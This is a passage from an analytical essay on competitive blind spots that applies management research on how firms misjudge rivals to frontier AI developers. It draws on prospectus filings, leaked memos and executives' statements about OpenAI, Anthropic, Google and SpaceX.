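
### Do entrants ignore their rivals or underrate them?

Cain and colleagues tested which of these mistakes people make. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a difficult one, then asked each person to choose one to compete on. The prize was $45 for one quiz and $90 for the other, and the researchers varied which quiz carried the larger prize. Competitors received lottery tickets according to their rank among those who chose the same quiz.

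Of the 160 participants, 107 chose the easy quiz. Their expected winnings averaged $2.52, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the difficult quiz, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch. Participants correctly predicted that the easy quiz would be more crowded, but they underestimated by how much.

A second experiment added the option of staying out of both competitions, and asked half the participants to estimate other people's scores and choices before making their own choice. Estimating first made almost no difference, with 65 per cent of that group choosing the easy quiz against 64 per cent of the rest. Entrants had considered their rivals and expected to beat them. If people crowded into easy markets because they forgot about their rivals, the reminder should have led fewer of them to choose the easy quiz.

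This can be reconciled with the 2007 findings, since people can pay some attention to competitors and still give them too little weight. But it suggests that telling executives to think about the competition will achieve little. They would need information that changed their estimate of how good their competitors are.

The quiz results may not carry over to whole industries. The researchers looked for a similar pattern in American records of new firms and found that more firms started in industries that people rated as easier to succeed in, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. But they called this part of the study speculative, and most of the raters were not the people starting the firms.

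Hardly anyone thinks training a frontier AI model is easy, so these experiments give no reason to expect too many entrants. They do suggest that the few who enter will believe they are better than the others. That belief may be partly justified, since the people who chose the difficult quiz in the first experiment were better at it than those who avoided it.

### When customers see a different set of rivals

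Managers may also misjudge the competition because they assume their customers see it as they do. Ng, Westgren and Sonka (2009), in *Competitive blind spots in an institutional field*, proposed that overconfident managers develop a "self-centered" view of competition, which blinds them to what customers believe along their value chain, the series of businesses a product passes through on its way to the final buyer.

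In a survey of the swine genetics industry, which supplies farmers with breeding pigs, members of the supply chain disagreed about which attributes mattered most in competition and which companies should be grouped together.

An earlier paper on the industry, Ng's *A Socio-Cognitive Basis for Strategic Groups* (2002), gives a reason for such disagreement that does not require overconfidence. It compares the views of breeding company managers with those of veterinarians, who are intermediaries, and farmers, who are the final customers. Managers plan strategy, so they have the most to gain from knowing how the companies compare, while farmers have the least. Ng therefore expected veterinarians' views to differ from the managers', and farmers' views to differ more.

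The survey is good evidence that people in one industry can see the same competitors differently, but weaker evidence that overconfidence is the cause. A breeding company's managers might know that farmers see the market differently but think the farmers are wrong. Dismissing the farmers' view would still be risky, because farmers choose which pigs to buy.

### Rivals with the same resources and different products

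The mistakes described so far mostly concern companies that managers already know they compete with. A company that has never sold a competing product is harder to notice.

Mark Bergen and Margaret Peteraf addressed this problem in 2002 by sorting possible competitors by whether they serve the same customer needs and whether they have similar resources, such as skills, equipment and distribution. A company that matches on both is a direct competitor. One that serves the same needs with very different resources, such as a video-call service competing with an airline for business travellers, is an indirect competitor. One with similar resources that serves other needs is a potential competitor, because it could enter the market fairly quickly.

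Managers can miss potential competitors for several reasons. They tend to classify other companies by product, and a potential competitor sells a different one. Their customers do not mention it because they cannot yet buy anything comparable from it. It takes no sales away, so managers see no drop in the monthly figures to investigate. In the sports shoe industry, for example, Western brands outsourced more and more of their production, and some suppliers in emerging economies learned to make the shoes and later bought brands of their own.

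Peteraf and Bergen (2003), in *Scanning dynamic competitive landscapes*, recommended identifying competitors by comparing what both their products and their resources can do, because another company's resources could do the same job even if they look different. They also pointed out that each firm faces its own set of competitors, so it cannot copy a list from another firm in the same industry.

For an AI developer, such a search might begin with companies that own many suitable chips and employ people who can train models, whatever those companies currently sell. The list could include a hedge fund, since DeepSeek grew out of one. A later section examines whether the leading developers noticed such newcomers in time.

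However, searching for potential competitors by their resources produces many false positives, because plenty of companies that could enter a market never do. A firm that treated them all as serious threats would have little time for other work.

### Are blind spots visible only in hindsight?

Blind spots are easy to identify in hindsight. Suppose a company ignores a thousand small firms, and one of them later takes half its customers. Historians will call that firm the company's blind spot and forget the other 999, although the managers treated all thousand alike and were right about nearly all of them. A sceptic could therefore say that "blind spot" is only a name for bad luck.

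The objection is serious for case histories, including Hawick. It also weakens the argument about overcapacity, because an observer who sees idle factories may conclude that managers forgot about their rivals when the managers had considered them and bet on stronger demand.

The experiments are much less vulnerable. Clark and Montgomery collected each team's perceptions and its competitors' reports during the game. Camerer and Lovallo set the payoffs in advance, so they could calculate before anyone entered how many entrants a market would support.

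Montgomery and colleagues worried that readers would find their results obvious in hindsight, so they asked 101 people at research seminars, most of them academics in marketing and economics, to predict how managers would explain the neglect of competitors' reactions. Only 39 per cent correctly chose low perceived value over high cost as the explanation. Montgomery and colleagues had also guessed wrong. The check is useful, but it concerns the reasons for the neglect more than whether the neglect was a mistake.

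Outside the laboratory, a reasonable test would count a competitor, or a competitor's decision, as a blind spot if information available to managers at the time gave it a substantial chance of affecting their firm and their plans made no allowance for it. The test would not depend on the outcome. Managers who ignored a 30 per cent chance that a supplier would enter their market had a blind spot even if the supplier stayed out, while managers who put the chance at 10 per cent and planned accordingly did not have one, even if the supplier entered.

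One case would rarely be enough, because people will disagree about how likely the company was to enter. A better study would start with an independent list of possible entrants, perhaps drawn up by Peteraf and Bergen's method, record which of them the managers were watching, and follow every company on the list for several years. If the unwatched companies entered about as often as the watched ones, the managers' choice of whom to watch was little better than chance. If the unwatched companies hardly ever entered, the managers were mostly right to ignore them, even if the one that did enter hurt their sales.

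Such a study would need a record of what managers believed before they knew the outcome. Later interviews are a poor substitute because people tend to remember expecting what happened, even when they didn't. For AI companies, the most useful records are dated documents, such as securities filings and internal messages, in which executives named their rivals before the outcome was clear.

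## Whom do AI developers name as their rivals?

Publicly traded American companies must describe their competition to investors, and many name their competitors. Researchers have used these disclosures to identify whom software companies see as rivals. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, which offered its shares to the public, makes it possible to do the same for a frontier developer.

### Reading rivals from annual reports

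Every listed American company files an annual report, known as a 10-K, with a section on competition. Thatchenkery and Katila (2021), in *Seeing What Others Miss*, used these sections to study 121 makers of infrastructure software, meaning the security, database and other programs that businesses need to run their computer systems. For each year from 1995 to 2012, they recorded a link from company A to company B if A named B as a competitor, and a link from B to A only if B also named A.

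A measure based on market overlap would miss this difference. It would treat two airlines that fly the same route as each other's competitors, even if the managers of one watch the other closely and the other's managers ignore them.

The companies also named rivals outside their own product categories, so a researcher who looked only within a company's category would have missed some of them. In one year, Internet Security Systems named nine competitors, only three of which were also security companies. Of the other six, two sold other kinds of infrastructure software, two made operating systems for servers, and two made hardware.

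Official industry codes are even cruder. Thatchenkery and Katila found 1,206 public companies classified under code 7372, "prepackaged software", and had to sort through their products to find the 121 they wanted. Anthropic's registration statement carries the same code, so anyone who relied on it would count nearly every company that sells ready-made software as an Anthropic competitor.

Thatchenkery and Katila checked in two ways whether these lists reflect what managers think, since lawyers might write them without managers ever considering them. For 32 of the companies, the competitors that executives mentioned in quarterly calls with analysts consistently appeared in the 10-K too. Thatchenkery and Katila also asked current and former executives to rate a list of software companies from one (not a competitor) to ten (an intense competitor). The executives regarded the companies in the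 10-K as significant threats and could not think of a relevant competitor that it had left out. On average, a company named six or seven competitors, close to the 6.46 that Clark and Montgomery's participants named when asked directly.

The analyst calls are the weaker check, because a company prepares its calls and its 10-K for the same investors. The interviews are more convincing, and so is the study's main result, which would be hard to explain if the lists were only legal padding. Companies went on to introduce more new products if their list of competitors was unusual, either because the companies on it ignored each other or because few others in their market had named them. The researchers suggest that companies learn little new from a rival everyone watches.

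Companies that often changed their list of competitors introduced fewer products. The researchers had predicted that they would introduce more, because new rivals would bring new ideas.

Researchers have since applied the method to other questions. Tian's *Common Ownership and Perceived Competition Networks* collects the competitors named in 10-K filings from 1995 to 2023 to study whether two companies stop regarding each other as competitors when the same large investors own shares in both. That question is relevant to AI because Google has invested in Anthropic and, reportedly, in SpaceX.

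AI companies' lists of competitors are harder to interpret than the software makers' lists. Most of the software companies sold into only one or two markets, whereas SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service. A prospectus also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show which competitors a company has added or dropped.

### SpaceX's lists

SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. In the competition section of its prospectus, SpaceX names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft as key competitors among AI model developers and platforms. It adds "various open source model providers" without naming any. It also lists Threads, Reddit and TikTok because it owns the social network X.

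Elsewhere in the same document, SpaceX gives a shorter list, describing Grok as one of the fastest-advancing frontier models "relative to peers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google". This list leaves out Meta and Microsoft. The longer list covers everybody who might take SpaceX's customers or advertisers, while the shorter one covers companies building comparable models. The shorter list is probably closer to what people who train models mean by "rival".

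SpaceX also chose a flattering comparison by comparing rates of progress. A company that starts late can improve faster than the leaders and still be behind them. If one model's test score rises from 40 to 60 while another's rises from 70 to 80, the first is improving twice as fast but is still 20 points lower. The sentence is therefore good evidence of whom SpaceX wants investors to compare it with, but poor evidence of how close SpaceX believes it is to them.

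SpaceX plans to sell spare computing capacity and says in the prospectus that this could put it in competition with a third set of companies: CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, and hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. SpaceX thus describes itself as a potential competitor in Bergen and Peteraf's sense.

SpaceX does not name Amazon among its AI rivals, although the word "hyperscalers" presumably covers it. It does name Amazon's satellite internet business in the section on connectivity.

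### Who names whom

Some of the most direct evidence of whom Anthropic and OpenAI see as rivals comes from what their chief executives have said and done. Fortune (2026) cites its December 2025 cover story, in which Dario Amodei thought Anthropic could overtake OpenAI as the world's largest AI company by revenue. According to Reuters, rumours about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI's Sam Altman to hurry out ChatGPT in November 2022.

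| Who is naming | Where | AI rivals named |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Competition section of its prospectus, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, unnamed open source providers |
| SpaceX | Passage comparing Grok with its "peers", 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Anthropic | Amodei's view in *Fortune*, December 2025 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Altman's reported order to staff, November 2022 | Anthropic |

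OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two developers that name each other. SpaceX names both, but neither names SpaceX. SpaceX may be watching two companies that give it little attention. That would not be surprising, since companies that are behind usually have more reason to watch the leaders than the leaders have to watch them, and Axios ranked Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX in mid-2026.

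But the one-sided entries are weak evidence, because the rows record different things. A competition section is supposed to cover the whole field. Amodei was discussing who would have the most revenue, so he had no reason to mention a company that was not a contender. Altman could not have been worried about xAI in November 2022, because it did not yet exist. Showing that Anthropic or OpenAI overlooks SpaceX would require a document in which that company set out to list its competitors and left SpaceX off.

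We can be more confident about the companies that are named, especially those that appear in different kinds of record. OpenAI appears both in a prospectus, which lawyers have reason to make complete, and in a magazine interview, where a chief executive has reason to look ambitious. Meta and Microsoft appear only in the longest and most cautious list, so the case for calling them SpaceX's close rivals in AI is weaker.

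Developers also use different measures to compare themselves with rivals. Amodei used revenue, while SpaceX, in its passage on its peers, used the speed of model improvement. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for business customers, distribution through cloud companies and investors' attention. Two companies can compete closely for investors' money without competing much for customers.

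Anthropic may also be watching for a capability as much as for particular companies. If Mowshowitz reads its registration statement correctly, Anthropic expects to lose without recursive self-improvement, so it has reason to worry about any laboratory that might achieve it first, even one with few customers. The next section covers whether the developers correctly judged the rivals they named.

### Renting computers to a competitor

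In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, 2026). The computers are in Colossus and Colossus II, the data centres that SpaceX built to train Grok. They include about 325,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, according to *SpaceX*, an article in the investment newsletter Robonomics that quotes SpaceX's revised filing. In its original filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes the agreement right after saying that it is training its own next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II.

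SpaceX names Anthropic as a key competitor in one part of its prospectus and as a very large customer in another. It also lists Google as a competitor in AI and Google Fiber as a competitor in broadband. Yet Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October, and reportedly owns around 6 per cent of the company, according to the newsletter.

The third tenant is Reflection AI, an American open source lab that will pay $150 million a month, according to the newsletter. Heffernan counted two of the three tenants as competitors, but SpaceX lists open source model providers among its key competitors, so all three probably qualify by SpaceX's own description.

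This is hard to reconcile with what SpaceX tells investors. SpaceX expects physical infrastructure to matter more than models in setting AI companies apart, and claims that no competitor has better control of it. Yet it has rented out a great deal of that infrastructure. If the two data centres hold about 780,000 GPUs, as the newsletter's estimates imply, Anthropic and Google together rent about 56 per cent of them. The estimates rest on public information and some assumptions, so the true share could be quite different.

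One explanation is that SpaceX had more chips than it could use. It refers to "excess capacity" in the competition section of its prospectus, and unused chips earn no revenue. Another is that SpaceX is used to serving rivals. It says in the prospectus that some competing satellite companies also pay it to launch their satellites. Managers who have launched competitors' satellites for years may see nothing odd in running a competitor's models.

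SpaceX also kept the right to end the arrangement. The first version of its filing allowed either company to leave with 90 days' notice, but the revised version allowed them to give that notice only after the first three months. Elon Musk called the deal a "180-day lease" and wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. He said SpaceX might need the computing capacity back.

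On those terms, the companies had committed to about six months, or at most $7.5 billion of the nearly $45 billion. The commitment may be short because the chips' owner regards Anthropic as a competitor and wants to be able to take them back. It could equally be short because Anthropic, which has the same right to leave, does not want to depend on a rival for three years. Stocktwits notes that Anthropic spreads its computing across several providers. The contract terms do not show which side asked for the exit clause.

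Anthropic has similar ties with other partners. City AM reports that many businesses use Claude through Amazon and Google. Anthropic therefore depends on companies with their own AI products to reach some of its customers.

### When only one partner sees a rival

Partnerships between competitors can go well. In *Competition in Collaboration*, Thatchenkery and Piezunka (2025) studied partnerships in the American software industry and found that problems arose mainly when partners disagreed about whether they were competitors. When only one partner saw the other as a competitor, the two were less likely to renew the partnership, even after the researchers controlled for market overlap. These partnerships also performed worse and were linked to litigation between the partners.

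Henning Piezunka told Knowledge at Wharton that in about 20 per cent of the partnerships in the researchers' data, only one company saw the other as a competitor. When both companies see a competitor, he explained, both bring lawyers and guard their information, and each gets the kind of partnership it expected. When neither does, they can share freely. In a mismatched partnership, one company shares its plans while the other protects its own and may copy what it learns. The researchers identified the mismatches from 10-K reports, which are public, so any of these companies could have checked how its partner saw it.

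SpaceX and Anthropic do not look like a typical mismatch. SpaceX named Anthropic as a competitor in the same prospectus that disclosed the contract to rent it chips, so Anthropic almost certainly knows how SpaceX sees it. Renting chips also requires less trust than developing a product together. Under the Google agreement, which the newsletter quotes, the customer keeps ownership of its models and data. The finding about software partnerships probably applies better to joint engineering than to a lease.

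A company can also turn a partner into a rival by treating it badly. Piezunka gives the example of Sony, which was developing a games console with Nintendo and had no plans to sell one of its own. The day after Sony announced the project at a trade fair, Nintendo announced that it was developing a console with Philips. Sony felt betrayed and used what it had learned to enter the market with the PlayStation. This is a single, tidy anecdote, and Sony may have had other reasons, but it shows how a list of competitors that was accurate before the quarrel would soon have been out of date.

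### Leaving out China and Russia

SpaceX estimates its total addressable market, meaning the yearly sales available to it and its competitors combined, at $28.5 trillion, of which AI accounts for $26.5 trillion. These global estimates exclude China and Russia.

With this estimate, SpaceX is telling investors not to count on sales in those countries. That doesn't mean SpaceX dismisses Chinese AI developers as rivals. A Chinese developer could still win customers from SpaceX in Brazil or Germany, particularly with an open-weight model that a local company can run on its own machines.

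In the more relevant competition section, SpaceX names no Chinese AI developer. The only name of Chinese origin is TikTok, which it lists as a social network. The absence of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot is notable because SpaceX names small competitors elsewhere. In satellite and broadband services it lists more than 20 companies, including obscure ones such as Lynk and Skylo.

However, SpaceX names no Chinese rocket makers or satellite operators either. The document seems to leave out Chinese companies in general, so the omission may have little to do with anyone's opinion of Chinese AI. The lawyers may have covered only the markets where SpaceX sells, or may have preferred not to name Chinese companies in an American defence contractor's prospectus.

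SpaceX may also have meant "various open source model providers" to include the Chinese laboratories, since all three have released open-weight models. If so, it knows about them but treats them as a group. The Hawick directors spoke of Asian producers in a similar way, yet one of them could describe a Hong Kong competitor's work in detail. We therefore can't tell from the phrase how much SpaceX's managers know about any of the laboratories.

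### What lawyers add and marketers leave out

Companies have good reasons to name too many competitors in a filing. If a company omits a rival that later takes its customers, shareholders may claim that it misled them, whereas adding an extra name carries almost no risk. American rules discourage padding by forbidding names that would mislead investors, but a cautious lawyer can still justify a long list. Companies can also protect themselves through wording. SpaceX, for example, introduces its key competitors with "among others", so nobody can accuse it of presenting the list as complete.

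Whether a filing names a company is therefore weak evidence of whether executives worry about it. The warnings in a prospectus's risk factors are weaker evidence still. Lists of competitors are most informative when a company makes an unusual choice, such as naming a small competitor that others in its market ignore. Such choices were also the ones that predicted new products in Thatchenkery and Katila's study.

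Comparison tables have nearly the opposite bias. When a developer releases a model, it often publishes the model's test scores next to those of competing models, and it chooses which models, versions and tests to include. The table is a useful guide to rivals because it presumably shows the models that the developer expects customers to consider. But a developer could leave out a model because it is too weak to be worth including, or because it is a rival strong enough to make the new model look bad. Independent test scores can help to distinguish these cases. If the missing model scores well below the others, the developer may not regard it as a competitor, but if it scores above the new model, the developer more likely left it out to avoid an unflattering comparison.

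Even an honest comparison table covers only what its maker thought to measure. A software company's board member told Thatchenkery and Katila that the company lost a major deal and then accepted the customer's offer to compare the two products side by side. The competitor's product had fewer features and would have lost a comparison based on them, but the customer's finance office could start using it with very little training. The board member admitted that his company had been "very dismissive" of this competitor. The company changed its research priorities only after seeing the customer's comparison.

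Finally, a published list gives one answer for a whole company, even if its people disagree. When Piezunka presented his research to fellow professors at Wharton, some objected that it should be obvious who is a competitor. He asked them to raise their hands if they considered New York University's business school a competitor, and about 30 to 40 per cent did. Employees of an AI company could easily disagree too, when a salesperson loses deals to one laboratory, a researcher worries about another's results, and the finance department is negotiating to rent computers from a third.

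## How accurately have the leading AI developers judged one another?

OpenAI's founders worried about Google from the start. One of them, Elon Musk, later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of their emails public. These emails are an unusually good record of how an AI laboratory's leaders discussed a rival in private. The evidence for more recent judgements is mostly leaked memos, testimony and social media posts, although revenue and model scores make some of those judgements easier to check.

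### The fear of Google, 2015 to 2018

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that somebody would probably build advanced AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's message from the court file.

The other emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 11 December 2015, hours before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who was joining. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Greg Brockman, another founder, later wrote that they gave everyone an extra $100,000 the day after the launch. OpenAI's leaders acted on unconfirmed news of a rival almost immediately, as they did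 with the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot in 2022.

Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would likely pass 10 per cent within two to three years, but might not pass 50. He presumably meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the work people can. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which is close to the advice Clark and Montgomery drew from their simulation. Three days later, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

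DeepMind had not built AGI by 2019. But an event with a 10 or 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen, so this doesn't show that Musk's estimate was too high.

The founders also tried to estimate Google's resources. In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research and had worked at Google, estimated that Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, had about 100,000 GPUs; OpenAI had 600. Companies rarely publish such counts, so the estimate is hard to check, but even if it was ten times too high, Google Brain had more than 16 times as many GPUs as OpenAI.

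The founders' most detailed argument about Google began on 31 January 2018. That day, Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and four top American universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Within the hour, Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

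Brockman replied that paper counts were a poor measure of OpenAI's progress because it didn't encourage its researchers to write papers. He preferred to count major demonstrations of working systems. He counted two in five years: DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2.

Karpathy made a better argument for Musk's side, based on money. DeepMind spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs, while its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $20 billion. He thought OpenAI could reach that scale only by attaching itself to Tesla. Musk agreed that nothing but Tesla could "even hope to hold a candle to Google".

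In December 2018, Musk estimated that unless OpenAI's execution and resources changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to have a good "dialogue bot" in 2019.

The bot took longer than that, but Google declared an emergency of its own when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. When OpenAI published some of Musk's emails in 2024, VentureBeat called it ironic that Google was now the company trying to catch up.

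Musk overestimated Google, though by less than the outcome suggests. His forecast of 0 per cent assumed that OpenAI's resources would not change dramatically, and they did. In March 2019, Altman told him that OpenAI had created a company that could take investment and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar deal. Musk was right that OpenAI needed billions, but he mistakenly thought only Tesla could supply them. He also assumed that the company with the most money, computers and papers would produce the most successful product.

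### The code red of December 2025

Google's advantages eventually caused OpenAI trouble. On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) says he called it "a critical time for ChatGPT". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work to improve the product and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents.

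Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier to wide praise. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Gemini's app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. It also reports that ChatGPT's website received 5.84 billion visits in November and Gemini's received 1.35 billion, but that Gemini's traffic had grown by 14.3 per cent in a month while ChatGPT's had fallen. If Gemini had kept growing at that rate and ChatGPT's traffic had stayed level, Gemini would have caught up in about 11 months, so Altman's alarm was early but reasonable.

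The label "code red" is weak evidence of how worried he was. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used such declarations to focus its staff on one topic. Delaying products meant to bring in revenue is better evidence, because it was expensive.

The warning's accuracy is hard to judge because OpenAI acted on it. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which put the company back on top of many closely watched benchmarks. This could mean the extra effort worked or Google's lead was never large. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said work on GPT-5.2 had begun months earlier and the code red had merely helped.

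Anthropic overtook OpenAI. A *Wall Street Journal* report of August 2026 traced OpenAI's difficulties to its leaders' early misjudgement of where the market was heading, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026). Altman had expected growth to come from consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, but the success of Claude Code showed that selling to software developers and their employers was more lucrative. Altman wrote in July that the past 12 months had not been OpenAI's best, and that this was mostly his responsibility.

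Some evidence of Anthropic's strength with businesses was available when Sam Altman declared the code red. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, put Anthropic's share of the business market at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. OpenAI disputed the figures because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders already knew Anthropic was a serious rival. Kahn and colleagues report that Claude had prompted an earlier code red, and OpenAI had optimised GPT-5.2 partly for coding. Still, OpenAI's leaders seem to have judged Google about right and given Anthropic too little weight.

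### OpenAI's revenue chief on Anthropic, April 2026

On 12 April 2026, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, sent staff a memo that criticised Anthropic's accounts, computing supply and strategy. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), she called Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) "inflated". The run rate was reportedly just over $30 billion, and Gizmodo reported that Dresser believed about $8 billion of it should not count.

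The dispute is about sales through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic can report revenue of $100, the gross figure, or $80, the net figure. Dresser correctly said that Anthropic used the gross figure. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 records these sales gross.

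Whether gross revenue is "inflated" is partly a matter of opinion, but the choice between gross and net revenue affects which company is ahead. In late November, Parekh put Anthropic's run rate at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. OpenAI would be ahead on a net basis if the cloud companies' share exceeded about 14 per cent of Anthropic's total and OpenAI's own figure needed no similar adjustment. Dresser's numbers for April implied a share of about 27 per cent.

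The accounting does not explain Anthropic's growth, however. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's revenue was about $16.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $16.3 billion for the whole first half of the year (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

Dresser also said that Anthropic had made a "strategic mistake" by not securing enough computing, and that customers were noticing slower and less reliable service, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's conduct suggests that it was short of computing. Within weeks it had agreed to rent SpaceX's data centres, and by late November, according to Parekh, it had committed $895 billion to computing, against OpenAI's $750 billion. These commitments are spread over many years, so they are a poor measure of how many chips each company had running, but they show how quickly Anthropic responded to the shortage.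 By October, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) was warning of the opposite danger, that Anthropic's commitments would reduce its margins if demand slowed.

She also predicted that Anthropic's focus on coding could become a liability as AI spread to other kinds of work. That had not happened by August, when the *Journal* credited Claude Code with most of Anthropic's growth.

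### Musk changes his mind

Musk had been far more dismissive of Anthropic. In September 2025, he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. That summer he had claimed that xAI would soon surpass every company except Google.

Lawyers asked Elon Musk about the xAI claim when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. According to The Slop News's summary of the testimony, he now ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google and the Chinese open-source models, and described xAI as much smaller. In July, he wrote that he had been "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no other company had released a model as good as Anthropic's latest (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

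Business figures support Musk's revised view better than model scores do. By August, according to the *Journal* report, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue growth and valuation, and in late November it had the higher run rate. Anthropic's models may have been the best available when Musk praised them in July, but on Parekh's scoreboard for November they tied with OpenAI's at 174.

### Why outside measures can mislead

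Musk, Altman and Dresser could each have cited a figure in their favour, because the available measures often rank the companies differently. On Parekh's scoreboard, Anthropic led in run rate, but OpenAI had the higher valuation, at $1.25 trillion against about $1.2 trillion.

User counts are no easier to compare. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had 650 million monthly users. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts, so the gap between the two products was probably larger than it looked. Revenue is also hard to compare. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* notes that private companies calculate it so opaquely that rivals can easily attack the figures.

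The most serious problem is that every laboratory has unreleased models. In December 2025, around the time of the code red, Chen said that OpenAI's internal models matched or exceeded Gemini 3, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Slack memo* (2025). Google's executives could not check this. If Chen was right, published rankings exaggerated Google's lead, and Altman's alarm had more to do with users than with the quality of OpenAI's research. If Chen was only trying to reassure people, the rankings may have been about right. A later section covers proposals to let outsiders evaluate unreleased models.

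Unreleased models can distort a developer's *perceived lead*, meaning how far ahead of its nearest rival it believes it is. Suppose laboratory A has released a model that scores 60 on a test and is developing one that scores 70. Laboratory B has released a model that scores 65 and is developing one that scores 66. Each knows its own best score but sees only the other's released model.

| | Best released model | Best internal model | Perceived lead | True lead |
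|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 60 | 70 | 70 − 65 = 5 | 4 |
| Laboratory B | 65 | 66 | 66 − 60 = 6 | −4 |

Both laboratories believe they are ahead, and the public ranking puts B first although A is ahead. Their perceived leads always add up to their total hidden progress, which here is 11 points, 10 at A and 1 at B. Hidden progress cannot be negative as long as each laboratory's best internal model is at least as good as its released one, so two laboratories that each compare their best internal model with the other's released one can never both believe they are behind.

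Executives at two rival companies sometimes both worry that they are losing. At least one of them must then be guessing what the other has not released, or looking at something besides test scores, such as users or money. Musk made a guess about unreleased work in July, when he wrote that Anthropic would "undoubtedly" have its next model ready soon.

### Overestimates, underestimates and accurate calls

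| Date and speaker | Judgement | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Musk | OpenAI would fail against Google, and only Tesla could help | OpenAI raised money elsewhere and released ChatGPT | Overestimated Google |
| September 2025, Musk | Anthropic could not win | By November 2026 it led OpenAI in run rate and matched its model score | Underestimated Anthropic |
| December 2025, Altman | Google threatened ChatGPT | ChatGPT's growth slowed, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI | Fairly accurate about Google, but gave Anthropic too little weight |
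| December 2025, Amodei | Anthropic could pass OpenAI in revenue | Run rates of $81 billion and about $70 billion | Accurate, if gross revenue counts |
| April 2026, Dresser | Anthropic reported gross revenue | Its registration statement confirmed it | Accurate |
| April 2026, Dresser | Anthropic had bought too little computing | It had committed more than OpenAI by November | Probably accurate, but underestimated its response |
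| April and July 2026, Musk | Anthropic was the leader | In November it led OpenAI in run rate but only matched its model score | Accurate on business, unclear on models |

These cases cannot give an error rate comparable to the one Clark and Montgomery calculated from their table of missed and imagined reactions. The teams in their study had to record every perception, but these cases come from journalists and lawyers, who pick out the judgements that make good stories or help a case. The cases also lean heavily towards OpenAI and Musk, whose quarrel made their correspondence public, and include no judgement by a Google or Meta executive.

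Musk in 2018 and Dresser in 2026 both described the present fairly well but misjudged what a company would do next. Google was vastly richer than OpenAI, as Musk said, but OpenAI found new investors. Anthropic probably was short of computing power, as Dresser said, but it rented a rival's data centres. This fits Zajac and Bazerman's argument that blind spots mostly concern decisions that competitors have yet to make.

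### Private beliefs and public statements

Private messages to a few colleagues are usually the best evidence of what people believed, but even these can be meant to persuade. In early 2018, Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla, and a bleak forecast of OpenAI's chances against Google supported that proposal. His fear was probably real, since he had described it two years earlier, when he had less to gain from it. But he may have chosen the phrase "certain failure" partly to strengthen his case.

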